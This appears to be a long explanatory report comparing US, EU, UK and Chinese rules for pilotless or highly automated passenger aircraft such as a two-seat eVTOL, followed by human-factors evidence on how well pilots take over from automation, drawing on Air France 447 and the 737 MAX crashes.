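The FAA planned to apply the en-route height limit to every powered-lift aircraft. The company developing the AW609 tiltrotor objected that it expected to use automatic hovering as low as 30 feet in search and rescue. AUVSI, a trade association for uncrewed vehicles, argued that the FAA was preventing the use of a safety-enhancing system in the phases of flight most prone to pilot error. The FAA reconsidered its plan. A minimum height gives the pilot time to take over, so the disagreement depends on whether the pilot is a useful backup that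 close to the ground.

The FAA requires commercial powered-lift aircraft on instrument flights to carry enough energy for an extra 45 minutes, or 30 minutes if they can use helicopter procedures and land vertically anywhere along the route. Vertical Aerospace, a British manufacturer, pointed out that electric aircraft can measure their remaining energy more precisely. The FAA replied that, even with accurate readings, aircraft need extra flying time to deal with unforeseen events.

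### What the FAA said about autonomous powered-lift

Section XI of the rule's preamble, "Autonomous Powered-Lift", responds to people who wanted Part 194 to go further. Sabrewing, a company developing cargo aircraft, argued that remote pilots should not need a powered-lift certificate if their aircraft has no manual flight controls. It said these pilots would only push buttons to change phases of flight, so testing their manual skill would serve no purpose. Sabrewing proposed that they hold a commercial certificate for any category of aircraft, with an instrument rating, and know the instrument procedures for rotorcraft.

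Another commenter asked for waivers for autonomous cargo flights to offshore platforms and other remote sites, where few people would be at risk and the FAA could collect early data. The commenter still thought these flights would need certified safety pilots to monitor them and perhaps take control.

The FAA replied that the regulation "only addresses piloted powered-lift" and that unmanned powered-lift were outside its scope, so it did not judge either proposal on its merits. It accepted that industry might develop autonomous powered-lift and that a later rulemaking "could be necessary", but it set no date. In the meantime, any unmanned aircraft outside Part 107, the rules for drones under 55 pounds, would need an exemption or some other FAA authorisation. Section XI therefore does not ban a self-flying two-seater or set a standard for its maker to meet.

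The rules for approving aircraft are more flexible. The FAA approves powered-lift as a "special class", which lets it write criteria for each unusual design instead of applying the standards for aeroplanes or helicopters. In principle, it could write criteria for an aircraft with no pilot. But a type certificate would cover only the design, and someone would still have to determine who performs the pilot's duties in Part 91.

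The landing button, a safety feature that most riders would want, could change which rules apply to the two-seater. US law defines an unmanned aircraft as one operated "without the possibility of direct human intervention from within or on the aircraft", whereas ICAO's usage depends on whether a pilot is on board. The US definition leaves unclear whether ordering a landing counts as direct intervention. If it does, the two-seater is not unmanned and comes under the ordinary rules for piloted aircraft; otherwise, it is an unmanned aircraft with a passenger in it.

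Congress has set a process for permanent powered-lift rules, but its timing depends on when commercial services start. Under the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, the FAA must set up an advisory committee on powered-lift within three years of issuing the first commercial operating certificate for such an aircraft, then start a rulemaking within 270 days of the committee's report. When the FAA wrote Part 194, leading manufacturers expected their type certificates in 2025. No eVTOL had been certificated by 1 December 2026, so the data the FAA is waiting for will arrive later than it had planned.

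### Part 108: drones without pilots

The FAA has proposed rules for flight without a conventional pilot, but they apply to drones. Part 108, proposed in August 2025, would allow routine flights beyond visual line of sight, meaning farther away than the people in charge can see. Operators now generally need individual waivers for such flights.

Under the proposal, the company operating the drones would be mainly responsible for them. An operations supervisor would oversee the whole operation, and flight coordinators would monitor the flights and intervene when necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate. Instead, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), operators would design their own training, keep detailed records and make sure that staff were qualified and fit for duty. They would also need cybersecurity policies, and some staff would have to pass government security checks. Like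 the function-by-function approach of ASTM's committee, this arrangement divides a pilot's work among a company, its employees and the software.

The proposal would put a flight coordinator on the loop, and its upper weight limit of 1,320 pounds is high enough for a small passenger aircraft. But CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* lists its uses as emergency response, infrastructure inspection, agriculture and logistics, not carrying passengers. A system that relies on company training and lighter design approval is easier to justify when a crash would destroy a parcel than when it would kill the person on board. The final rule is unlikely to open this route to a private rider.

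Most of the controversy has been about right of way, which was the subject of more than half of the roughly 3,100 substantive comments, according to DroneXL (2026). The proposal would give drones priority over some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position, which partly reverses the usual duty to see and avoid. A drone can detect a broadcast more easily than a silent aircraft, but pilots without the equipment would have to give way to a small drone they may not be able to see. The FAA reopened the comment period until 11 February 2026 to hear more about the issue.

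The rule has also missed several deadlines. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that an earlier version reached the White House office that reviews regulations in late 2024, but went back to the FAA when the administration changed. A June 2025 executive order then set a deadline for the final rule, which DLA Piper calculated as 2 April 2026. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the FAA sent the final rule for White House review on 10 July 2026 without making its contents public. It was still under review on 3 December 2026, so nobody can fly under it yet.

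### Experimental certificates and the eVTOL pilot program

Manufacturers can fly aircraft that have no type certificate if they get an experimental certificate. The FAA issues these for purposes that include research and development, showing that a design complies with the rules, crew training, market surveys and flying amateur-built aircraft. Section 91.319 forbids using the aircraft for any other purpose or carrying people or property for hire. The FAA can add limits for each aircraft, including on who may be on board.

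A research and development certificate lets a company flight-test automation before showing that it is safe enough for the public. The company can keep a safety pilot on board, as Joby did in its automated Cessna Caravan. The certificate does not let a customer use the prototype for private trips.

Under section 21.195, a manufacturer can use a market-survey certificate for market surveys, sales demonstrations and training customers' crews, normally after the aircraft has flown at least 50 hours. A prospective buyer could go along on a demonstration flight with the company's pilot, but the certificate would not cover the buyer's own trips after the purchase.

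The amateur-built route gives private owners the most freedom. Someone who builds most of an aircraft for education or recreation can get an experimental certificate for it without a type certificate, and then use it for personal travel within its operating limits. An amateur could in principle build a highly automated two-seater this way, but whoever serves as its required pilot would still need a licence under section 61.3. Part 103 removes the licence requirement but does not allow a second seat.

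The June 2025 executive order that set the Part 108 deadline also created the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program. It required the FAA to choose at least five projects in which state, local, tribal or territorial governments work with private companies. The projects can cover passenger transport, cargo, medical response and access to rural areas. The program ends three years after the first project begins operating.

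The pilot program is a trial in which companies fly with the FAA's cooperation and the agency collects data for later rules. It does not repeal any of the sections above, so each flight still needs an approved basis, such as an experimental certificate, a waiver or an exemption. Private individuals cannot apply, so the rider could take part only as a passenger or test subject in somebody else's project, if its approval allowed a person to travel without a pilot.

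### Forbidden, or without a path

A trip is forbidden if it would break a rule now in force. It lacks a path if it needs an approval for which the FAA has no settled standard or procedure. The two-seater meets both kinds of obstacle, depending on the route:

| Route | What stops the rider from travelling alone | Kind of obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Certificated powered-lift that requires a pilot | The rider would be serving as its pilot without a certificate | Forbidden |
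| Certificated powered-lift that requires no pilot | Part 194 does not cover it, and nobody holds the pilot's duties | No path, except through exemptions |
| Part 103 ultralight | The second seat | Forbidden as an ultralight |
| Part 107 small drone | The 55-pound limit | Outside the rules |
| Proposed Part 108 | The rule is not in force and is meant for other uses | No path yet |
| Amateur-built aircraft | The rider has no pilot certificate | Forbidden |
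| Research or market-survey aircraft | Private travel is not a permitted purpose | Forbidden |
| eVTOL Integration Pilot Program | Only governments and their partner companies take part | Closed to individuals |

If the rules forbid a trip, the rider can often change the plan to comply. They could bring a qualified pilot in the second seat of an aircraft approved for piloted flight, or buy an automated single-seater that meets the ultralight limits and keep a lookout themselves. They could also earn a pilot certificate and fly a light aircraft with simplified controls, which section 22.180 of the FAA's 2025 MOSAIC rule provides for.

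Where the rules offer no path to approval, changing the plan does not help, and someone has to persuade the FAA to grant an exemption or write a new rule. Anyone may petition for either, so a manufacturer could ask to carry people without a pilot before the FAA writes general rules. It would have to show why the exemption was in the public interest and how the flights would remain safe. For the two-seater, that means explaining who would watch for traffic, who could stop the flight, and what would happen if the automation failed with only a non-pilot on board. An exemption opens a market much more slowly than a general rule, because it permits its holder to conduct only the operation it covers.

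## What Europe, the United Kingdom and China require today

In the United States, the rider of the self-flying two-seater cannot travel alone because no rule assigns the pilot's duties to anyone else. The European Union and the United Kingdom have a legal category for unmanned aircraft that carry people, but neither has finished the rules for flights in that category. China has gone furthest, certifying both a two-seat aircraft with no pilot on board and the companies that operate it.

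### A European category with few rules in it

The EU sorts drone flights into three categories by risk under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947*. An "open" flight needs no permission, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kg, stay within 120 metres of the ground and, with few exceptions, remain within the remote pilot's sight. A flight that breaks one of these limits usually falls into the "specific" category, where the operator must assess the risks and normally needs an authorisation from the national authority. The riskiest flights fall into the "certified" category, which has the requirements closest to those of ordinary aviation.

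An unmanned aircraft that carries people falls into the certified category. The aircraft and its operator must both be certified, and the remote pilot needs a licence "where applicable". The regulation makes no exception for short trips or for flights without a fare, so an owner riding alone in the two-seater would be in the same category as an air-taxi company. Because the regulation defines an operator as any person or company that operates an unmanned aircraft, the owner would have to obtain an operator's certificate or find a certified company to run the flights.

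The phrase "where applicable" allows for the possibility of flights with no remote pilot. The regulation defines an autonomous operation as one flown "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". This definition uses ICAO's strict test and is narrower than the description EASA gives the public.

This definition mentions only the remote pilot, so a flight in the two-seater would be autonomous if nobody on the ground could intervene, even though the rider could end it at any time by pressing the landing button. That button might stop the aircraft from counting as unmanned in US law, but probably not in Europe. An unmanned aircraft there is one without a pilot on board, and pressing a button to land hardly makes the rider a pilot.

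The rules for the certified category specify who needs approval but contain little guidance for operators on how to fly. Certified flights must follow the "applicable" requirements of three older regulations, which cover the rules of the air, air operations and collision avoidance, but the drone regulation does not list which requirements apply. Someone planning a pilotless passenger service would have to work out, for example, which of an airline captain's duties pass to a person on the ground.

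EASA has planned to write more detailed rules. An older version of its rulemaking programme, reproduced by Unmanned Airspace, divides certified flights into three types. One type includes unmanned air taxis carrying passengers along predefined routes in and out of cities, in airspace with digital traffic services for drones.

The rules for approving the aircraft themselves are much further along than the rules for carrying passengers in them. The Commission adopted regulations on the airworthiness of certified drones in 2024, and EASA's *NPA 2024-06* (2024) proposed ways for manufacturers to show that their designs comply.

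EASA's June 2026 drone proposal covers flights outside the certified category. According to DroneXL (2026), it would create standard scenarios, which are sets of conditions that an operator declares it will follow, for agricultural drones weighing up to 750 kg. China's EH216-S weighs at most 620 kg at take-off. An operator could therefore fly a crop sprayer after making a declaration, while a lighter aircraft with a person inside would need a certified design and a certified operator. The difference makes sense because a passenger is exposed to any crash, whereas a farmer can keep people out of the field.

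Europe also has little experience with flights beyond the remote pilot's sight. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA issues its proposals to introduce a "U-space light" category* cites an EASA survey of 11 member states, in which 496 of 2,486 active authorisations were for such flights. Only 89 of those were for economically viable operations, and most were in Germany and Norway. Any pilotless air taxi would fly beyond its remote pilot's sight with people on board.

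### European rules for VTOL aircraft with a pilot

The EU's route for eVTOLs requires a pilot. Regulation (EU) 2024/1111 covers manned "VTOL-capable aircraft", the EU's term for aircraft that can take off and land vertically but are not conventional helicopters or aeroplanes. It is part of a Commission package for piloted air taxis and drones in the specific category. ERTICO's *Commission paves way for safe integration of air taxis* describes the taxis as small commercial aircraft that make short flights on demand. The package includes licence requirements for air taxi pilots and airworthiness requirements that address the aircraft's digital security and physical soundness.

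In 2025 EASA published guidance on how to comply. Pilots train for a type rating, as they do under the US powered-lift rule. EASA adapted the courses to unusual designs and widened the theory to draw on several categories of aircraft. It also introduced the term "fuel/energy" into the material on the rules of the air, so that it can cover battery charge as well as fuel.

These changes adapt the pilot's job to a new kind of aircraft but still leave all of it to a human. They help trained pilots who want to fly air taxis, but not riders who have never learned to fly. EU law therefore offers two separate routes, one with a qualified pilot on board and one in which everyone on board is a passenger. An owner who can give the aircraft some directions but has no licence does not count as a pilot under the first route and is treated like any other passenger under the second.

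### What the UK inherited

Britain kept the EU's drone regulations after Brexit, and the UK version of *Article 2 Definitions* has the same wording on autonomous operation. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK regulator, clarifies in *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions* that a drone returning home automatically after losing its command link is not carrying out an autonomous operation.

Without this guidance, a remotely piloted aircraft would arguably become autonomous every time its radio failed, because nobody can intervene while the link is down, and that meets the definition. The CAA in effect classifies the flight by how it was meant to work and treats the lost link as an emergency within it. This is convenient for the law because the flight has a remote pilot throughout. It also means that a person may not be able to intervene at every moment of a "remotely piloted" flight.

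The Department for Transport and the CAA asked the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, to find out whether this inherited law was ready for highly automated aircraft. *Aviation Autonomy* (2024), a summary of the Commission's first consultation, concluded that the law needs reform before remotely piloted aircraft can carry passengers.

In the UK, as in the EU, passenger flights belong in the certified category. The main difficulty was incomplete regulation rather than a prohibition. There were no technical specifications for certifying an unmanned aircraft, no decision on which existing airworthiness rules applied to one, and no guidance on which rules of the air did. The Law Commission knew of no certified unmanned aircraft in the UK.

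### The Law Commission's 2026 recommendations

The Law Commission published its final report on 20 May 2026. According to the summary, *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), certification should become easier. International airworthiness standards for remotely piloted aircraft were due to apply from 26 November 2026, and the Commission understood that the UK intended to adopt them, so it recommended no further reform on that point. The operating rules needed more work because the law still set no detailed duties for flights in the certified category and did not specify what an operator had to show to get a certificate.

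In its report, the Law Commission decided against creating a "flight supervisor" role for now. Some people in the industry had wanted this new legal role for someone who oversees several aircraft that mostly fly themselves. Under the existing definition, anyone who watches an automatic flight and can change its course is already a remote pilot, and the Commission thought nobody yet had enough experience to define a separate role.

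This means a person can do very little and still count as the pilot. A supervisor who steps in once in a thousand flights has the same legal status as one who steers the whole way. The advantage is that a court or an accident investigator always knows who was responsible, but the supervisor is responsible for much of what the software does. This is the authority–responsibility mismatch again, and it gets worse as the number of aircraft per supervisor rises. The Law Commission left that number to the CAA. If the CAA lets one person pilot several aircraft at once, the report recommends stating this explicitly in the regulations. ICAO's new standards for international flights allow only one aircraft per pilot at a time.

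Under the recommendations, the remote pilot of a commercial passenger flight would take on the duties of the commander, the legal name for the pilot in command of such a flight. Many of these have little to do with flying:

- **Before departure.** The remote pilot would have to ensure that the aircraft is airworthy and properly loaded, even if ground staff or sensors do the actual checks.
- **Unfit passengers.** The remote pilot would have to keep a dangerously drunk or drugged person off the aircraft.
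- **Briefings and seat belts.** Someone else could give the safety briefing or check the belts, but the remote pilot would answer for it.
- **Disorder on board.** The remote pilot could authorise a passenger to restrain another. If there was no time to ask and the danger was immediate, a passenger could act alone.

Operators would also have to ensure that passengers could contact a crew member at any time. This matters most when no crew are on board, because a frightened or ill passenger would otherwise have nobody to ask for help. The remote pilot would need a licence, and flying while impaired by drink or drugs would be a crime, as it is for pilots on board.

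The Law Commission wrote these recommendations with air taxis in mind, since it expects flights with passengers and a remote pilot to be commercial. It also recommended reading "pilot" as including "remote pilot" in the general flight rules, which would cover some private flights. But the recommendations suit an owner less well if they ride in their own aircraft while a friend or hired supervisor oversees the flight from the ground, because the Commission assumes a company that employs the crew, maintains the aircraft and has emergency procedures.

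### Changing who is in control during a flight

An aircraft might fly autonomously over open country and have a remote pilot only for take-off and landing. Existing regulation does not deal with such transfers of control, and the Law Commission found very little discussion of them by regulators or industry. The Commission did not recommend allowing them because there was too little information to decide what would make them safe.

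If the government allows switching, the report recommends rules that set the conditions for a transfer and identify who is legally responsible before, during and after it. Responsibility during the transfer is the hardest to assign, because a rule can fix the moment it moves to the new pilot, but that pilot may need longer to understand the state of the flight.

For flights that nobody can interrupt, the Law Commission would move much of the responsibility to the operator. Current rules for autonomous drones in the specific category require the operator to allocate the remote pilot's duties, such as avoiding collisions. The Commission notes that this is difficult when there is no pilot to take them on, so it recommends requiring the operator to use an aircraft that can perform those duties itself.

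The report makes no formal recommendation on most of the duties involved in autonomous passenger flights. It leans towards making the operator legally responsible for overall safety but free to delegate practical tasks. One option is a different kind of flight supervisor, who would be responsible for things such as seat belts and accident reports but could not intervene in the flight.

The Law Commission does not expect autonomous flight in the medium term, or approval of the most advanced AI in aircraft for at least a decade. These forecasts are as much about regulation and evidence as about software, because capable software might arrive well before anyone has enough flight data to certify it.

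None of the recommendations is law yet. The Law Commission's impact assessment classes the measure as primary legislation, meaning an Act of Parliament. According to the Commission's project page, *Aviation autonomy*, the next step is up to the government. Ministers were to give an interim response within six months of publication, by 20 November 2026, and are to give a full one within a year of publication.

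### China's pilotless two-seater

The EH216-S is a small electric multicopter with two seats, both for passengers. EHang, its Chinese manufacturer, applied for a type certificate in December 2020, when no country had airworthiness standards for an unmanned aircraft that carried people. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) therefore wrote special conditions for this one model, much as the FAA writes criteria for each powered-lift design. China presented them to other governments in an ICAO working paper, *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System* (2022).

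The CAAC issued the conditions in February 2022. According to EHang's *Airworthiness Certification Process*, the company finished its compliance test flights in August 2023. The CAAC issued the type certificate on 12 October 2023. *A Small Step for EHang, a Giant Leap for eVTOL* (Tacke and Gou, 2023) reports that it was the first for any eVTOL and the first for a pilotless passenger aircraft.

The CAAC certified the EH216-S as an unmanned aircraft system, which consists of the aircraft, a ground control station and the data links between them. In a conventional aircraft, the pilot's controls are on board, so the regulator inspects them as part of the aircraft. The EH216-S is controlled from the ground station, and certifying the whole system brings those controls under the same approval as the aircraft. The flight manual must list the ground station's approved part numbers and software versions,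 so an operator cannot run the aircraft from equipment of its own choice.

The certificate is ordinary rather than restricted or special, but it has tight limits. Tacke and Gou give a range of 30 km, a top cruising speed of 90 km/h and a ceiling of 120 metres above the ground. The aircraft can stay up for 25 minutes with a quarter of its battery in reserve. It needs two operators on the ground, but the published limits did not include the number of aircraft those two people could handle at once.

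Just after the certificate was issued, Tacke and Gou doubted that an aircraft with these limits would have much commercial use. They thought the FAA and EASA were highly unlikely to accept the approval, and they wanted the CAAC to be more open about how it had reached its decision. Their concern is reasonable, because the special conditions set out what EHang had to show but don't include the test results or analysis that persuaded the regulator.

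### What the ground crew must be able to do

In normal flight, the EH216-S follows its flight plan without anyone steering it. The special conditions still require a ground station from which the remote crew can monitor, control and communicate with the aircraft. The main tasks are these:

| The crew's task | What the special conditions require |
|---|---|
| Choose the flight | Routes that are easy to recognise and hard to select by mistake; a warning before take-off if the plans of several aircraft conflict |
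| Monitor it | Flight, navigation and power readings from which the crew can see trends; a display of the state of the data links |
| Respond to trouble | Prompt, clear warnings, with sound for important failures; an alert if the aircraft cannot complete its plan |
| Talk to passengers | Voice calls that either side can start, and pictures from inside and outside the cabin |
| Fly manually | Simple controls that are hard to misuse and cannot take the aircraft beyond its safe flight limits |
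| Hand over | Changes between ground stations that do not endanger the flight or interrupt control, monitoring and recording |

"Manual" flight here gives the crew much less control than hand-flying. The crew can direct where the aircraft goes, but the flight computers balance the rotors and block any command that would exceed the aircraft's limits. The crew can therefore take over the manoeuvre and mission loops, but never the motion loop.

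The conditions aim to avoid relying on fast human reactions. Operating the station must not take exceptional strength, skill or alertness. A fault in one propulsion unit must not make the others depend on immediate crew action. When EHang sets the minimum crew, it must consider what happens if a crew member is incapacitated.

The conditions also require a backup for the command and monitoring links. If these links use commercial mobile networks, the backup must come from a different provider. A single failure in a safety-related link must not be able to cause a hazard. If the connection drops, the system must try to restore it while the aircraft flies independently and responds to events according to its own condition.

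The aircraft must also detect and avoid terrain, obstacles and bad weather, and alert the crew when it leaves its planned route to do so. The English version lists "other UAs" (unmanned aircraft) among the hazards but does not specifically mention aircraft with pilots. The omission may come from the translation. If it does not, keeping the EH216-S away from helicopters depends partly on where the authorities let it fly.

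Passengers get a way to call the crew, a fire extinguisher and exits they can open. The requirements for the crew interface and the flight controls include no way for passengers to steer or land the aircraft, so only people on the ground can take over.

### From certificate to passenger service

A company needs more than a type certificate to sell flights. In 2024, EHang obtained a certificate to mass-produce the EH216-S. In March 2025, according to EHang, the CAAC issued the first operator certificates for pilotless aircraft that carry people. The rules for operating the aircraft were also incomplete when the CAAC approved the design. Tacke and Gou listed the qualifications and licences of ground operators among the gaps that the CAAC still had to fill.

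Stovold and Wilson list sightseeing and tourism among the permitted uses, which suit an aircraft that can fly for less than half an hour and has to stay low. If AIN's report that nobody bought an air-taxi ticket in 2026 includes China, passenger service there had not expanded beyond sightseeing and trial flights to everyday transport by the end of November. The certificates allow companies to carry passengers, but they don't record how many passengers have flown or how often the ground crew had to step in.

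This route also suits passengers better than owners. A person with no flying skills can ride in an EH216-S because a certified company supplies the crew, the ground station and the maintenance. An owner does not get these by buying the aircraft, so a private trip in the two-seater would still need an organisation to provide them.

### Does China allow full autonomy?

The EH216-S is not fully autonomous under the strict legal definition, although EHang calls it an "autonomous" air vehicle and people often cite it as proof that China permits fully autonomous passenger flight. The special conditions require a ground station from which a crew can take control, and the certificate requires two people to run it. Under EU or UK law, the aircraft would be remotely piloted. It would still be remotely piloted during periods when the data link is down, at least under the CAA's guidance.

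On a looser definition, the claim is largely right. The aircraft flies its route, avoids obstacles and copes with a lost link by itself, which is close to EASA's everyday description of an autonomous drone. Under the special conditions, it should "fly autonomously according to the flight plan", which describes normal flight and does not exclude a human override.

A scale by the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation regulators, shows where the EH216-S falls between these definitions by grading each function of an aircraft separately. According to the Law Commission, a human supervises the machine and steps in as needed at Level 3, can wait for an alert at Level 4, and cannot intervene in real time at Level 5. The EH216-S's route-following seems to belong at Level 3 or 4, depending on how closely the crew has to watch, and its flight during a lost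 link resembles Level 5. The Law Commission thought the scale would be hard to write into law, because the law has to classify the whole aircraft as either remotely piloted or autonomous.

China's general drone law does not settle whether a person must be able to take over an autonomous personal aircraft. The Interim Regulations on the Administration of Unmanned Aircraft Flights, in force since January 2024, sort drones into five classes. The definitions of the three lightest classes require that a person be able to take control at any time in flight. The definition of a large unmanned aircraft, over 150 kg at take-off, contains no such condition, but large aircraft need airworthiness approval and their operators on the ground need licences.

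The EH216-S is a large unmanned aircraft, so the requirement for human control comes mainly from its own special conditions and certificate. The CAAC could write different conditions for another model. It told ICAO that it would use its experience with EHang to develop standards for pilotless passenger aircraft generally. Those standards will be better evidence of whether China intends to keep a person available to take control.

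The arrangements differ most in how far each authority has got with flights that have no pilot on board:

| Rules | Who must be able to intervene | From where | May passengers fly without a pilot on board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, piloted VTOL-capable aircraft | A pilot with a type rating | On board | No |
| EU, unmanned aircraft carrying people | A remote pilot, unless the authorities approve an autonomous operation | The ground | In principle, with a certified aircraft and operator, but the detailed operating rules are missing |
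| UK, unmanned aircraft carrying people | The same as in the EU; the Law Commission would give a remote pilot the commander's duties | The ground | Not in practice until the law changes |
| China, EH216-S | A remote crew of two | The ground control station | Yes, with a certified operator and within the aircraft's limits |

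## How well people take over from automation

When the software fails, the pilot in command in US law, the remote pilot in the UK and the ground crew of the EH216-S all have to notice the failure, work out what it means and act in time. For decades, researchers have studied how well people do this, mostly in industrial plants and airliners. They have found that people are poor at watching reliable machines and often slow to understand a failure, but that skilled crews have saved flights in situations nobody had planned for.

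### The hardest work with the least practice

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of the problem, based on industrial plants. She wrote that designers often regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the automation and takes over if it goes wrong.

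Taking over requires a physical skill that fades without use. An experienced operator can change an industrial plant's output smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and then corrects too far the other way. After a long spell of only watching, the experienced operator may handle the plant like a novice. The work is also harder than usual, because people mostly take over when something has already gone wrong. If the plant then responds oddly, the operator cannot easily tell whether the cause is the original fault or their own clumsy correction.

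Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of what the system is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act at once doesn't have that time and must make decisions with very little information.

Bainbridge found it ironic that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely get to practise. This conflicts with the main attraction of personal aircraft, which is that the owner needs little training. She also thought that operators could not be expected to handle failures that develop within a few seconds. Such failures need a reliable automatic response, and she argued that engineers should not build the system if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

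Designers have kept relying on takeover partly because it is cheap. *Stick and rudder not required* (Head, 2020) cites Carl Dietrich, co-founder of the eVTOL developer Jump Aero, who explained that an aircraft maker could either pay for extra layers of backup or have the automation switch itself off and leave the flying to the pilot, who had to be qualified anyway. That reasoning fails if the person on board is not qualified.

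### Vigilance, awareness and skill

The argument in Bainbridge's paper rests partly on measurements. In vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, which leaves the question of who will notice if the alarm stops working.

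*Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), a review written for the US research organisation MITRE, covers analyses of automation-related accidents. It includes a survey in which 47 experts largely agreed that pilots are ill-suited to monitoring automation for long periods, and a 1976 experiment in which seven pilots flew instrument approaches in a Boeing 737 simulator. The pilots looked at the flight director, the display that shows how to steer, 73% of the time when flying by hand and 50% of the time with the autopilot on. The automation changed where they looked, but spreading attention over more instruments is not necessarily worse monitoring.

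Even an attentive pilot may see nothing wrong, because an autopilot can hide a problem by correcting for it. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 lost power on one engine near San Francisco. The autopilot compensated until it reached the limits of its control. When the captain disengaged it, the aircraft went into a steep dive, from which the crew recovered.

Pilots can also lose track of what they have set the automation to do. In January 1992 an Air Inter A320 crashed near Strasbourg, apparently because the crew had selected a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. An A320 crew approaching San Diego in 1990 made almost the same mistake and caught it only after the aircraft had gone below its minimum altitude. An FAA team that examined accident and incident reports in 1996 found incorrect settings in 28% of them. Only 6% involved pilots who did not know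 which mode the automation was in, but the team pointed out that people are unlikely to report something they are unaware of.

Evidence on skill fade is less direct, but a busy airline pilot may do very little hand-flying. According to France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, one of the copilots on Air France flight 447 had flown 368 hours in the six months before the accident, with only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. Airline pilots do most of their hand-flying close to the ground, so he would have spent nearly all of those hours watching the autopilot. These figures measure only how much he practised, so they cannot show how much ability he had lost.

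Gawron concludes that the recurring problems with automation are poor vigilance, skill degradation, trust in automation and complacency. The accidents she cites cannot show how common these problems are, because the analysts chose cases in which automation had played a part and left out flights on which monitoring worked.

The design of the automation may be more to blame than the people using it. Gawron reproduces a 1995 classification of complaints about flight-deck automation, drawn from the literature, accident and incident reports, and other sources. In it, 44% of the citations fall under design and 56% under use. But more than half of the "use" group are problems that poor design creates for pilots, so design accounts for about 77% of the total. If design is the main cause, better displays and simpler modes might prevent many failed takeovers, though they would not help anyone stay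 alert for longer than half an hour.

### Air France 447: a crew that took over at once

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) explains that ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings then disagreed and the autopilot disconnected. The BEA's final report gives the sequence that followed:

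| Time after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The copilot in the right seat says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds; the nose rises to 11 degrees within about ten seconds |
| About 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | A stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds; the copilot selects high thrust and keeps pulling up |
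| 92 seconds | The other copilot takes control without saying so, and the first takes it back almost immediately |
| About 97 seconds | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recording ends |

All 228 people on board died. A stall happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the copilot mostly raised it.

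He announced that he had control as soon as the autopilot disconnected, while the aircraft was still flying steadily. But he did not understand the situation, so a test that measured only his reaction time would have given him a good mark. The BEA, quoted by FlightGlobal, attributed his excessive inputs to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection".

Training was also a factor. Both copilots had practised in a simulator during the previous months how to fly with unreliable airspeed readings. But AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that neither had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, where it needs more delicate handling.

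The warnings made the crew's task harder. Once the aircraft was falling steeply, its recorded speeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped, even though the stall continued. When the copilot pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid and the warning sounded again. A pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was the mistake.

### The 737 MAX: four seconds to respond

The automation disconnected on Air France 447, but in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes it kept acting on false information, and the pilots had to work out that they needed to stop it.

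Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to counter the aircraft's tendency to pitch up in some conditions. MCAS relied on one of two vanes that measure the angle of the airflow. When that vane failed on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crashes killed 346 people. According to Head, regulators had certified the aircraft on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly to any MCAS failure within four seconds.

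The checklist for a runaway stabiliser, the movable tail surface that MCAS controlled, would have disabled the software, but the crews first had to recognise which problem they had. The stick shaker was warning of a stall, and other alerts showed that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. No message indicated that the vane had failed or that MCAS was active. On both aircraft, a software error kept the light meant to show a disagreement between the two vanes from working. Boeing did not tell airlines that MCAS existed until two weeks after the first crash. Some commentators nevertheless blamed the pilots for not following the checklist.

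The US National Transportation Safety Board found that neither Boeing's safety assessment nor its simulator tests had examined how the combined alerts would affect pilots' choice of procedure. Four seconds might be a reasonable response time for a pilot who sees a single, familiar fault in a simulator, but a pilot who has to choose between several explanations while the aircraft is diving may need longer.

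Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act directed the FAA to make manufacturers use realistic pilot response times when they assess significant changes to an airliner design. Manufacturers must also disclose to the FAA any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a crew command. After a two-year grace period, the Act barred the FAA from certifying airliners that lack a crew-alerting system that helps pilots prioritise their response. In 2022, Congress relaxed that deadline for designs already under review, including the remaining MAX versions, in return for safety improvements.

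These provisions cover large transport aircraft, so they do not directly bind the maker of a two-seat eVTOL. The FAA could still ask for the same realism when it writes criteria for an individual powered-lift design.

After the crashes, some people wanted to give more control back to pilots. Justin Paines, Joby's chief test pilot, called that "absolutely the wrong thing to do" and argued that designers should avoid partial automation, which works until it fails and then depends on the pilot. Paines has a commercial interest in highly automated aircraft, but both sides assume that people are a weak backup for software they do not understand.

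### When the other pilot is asleep

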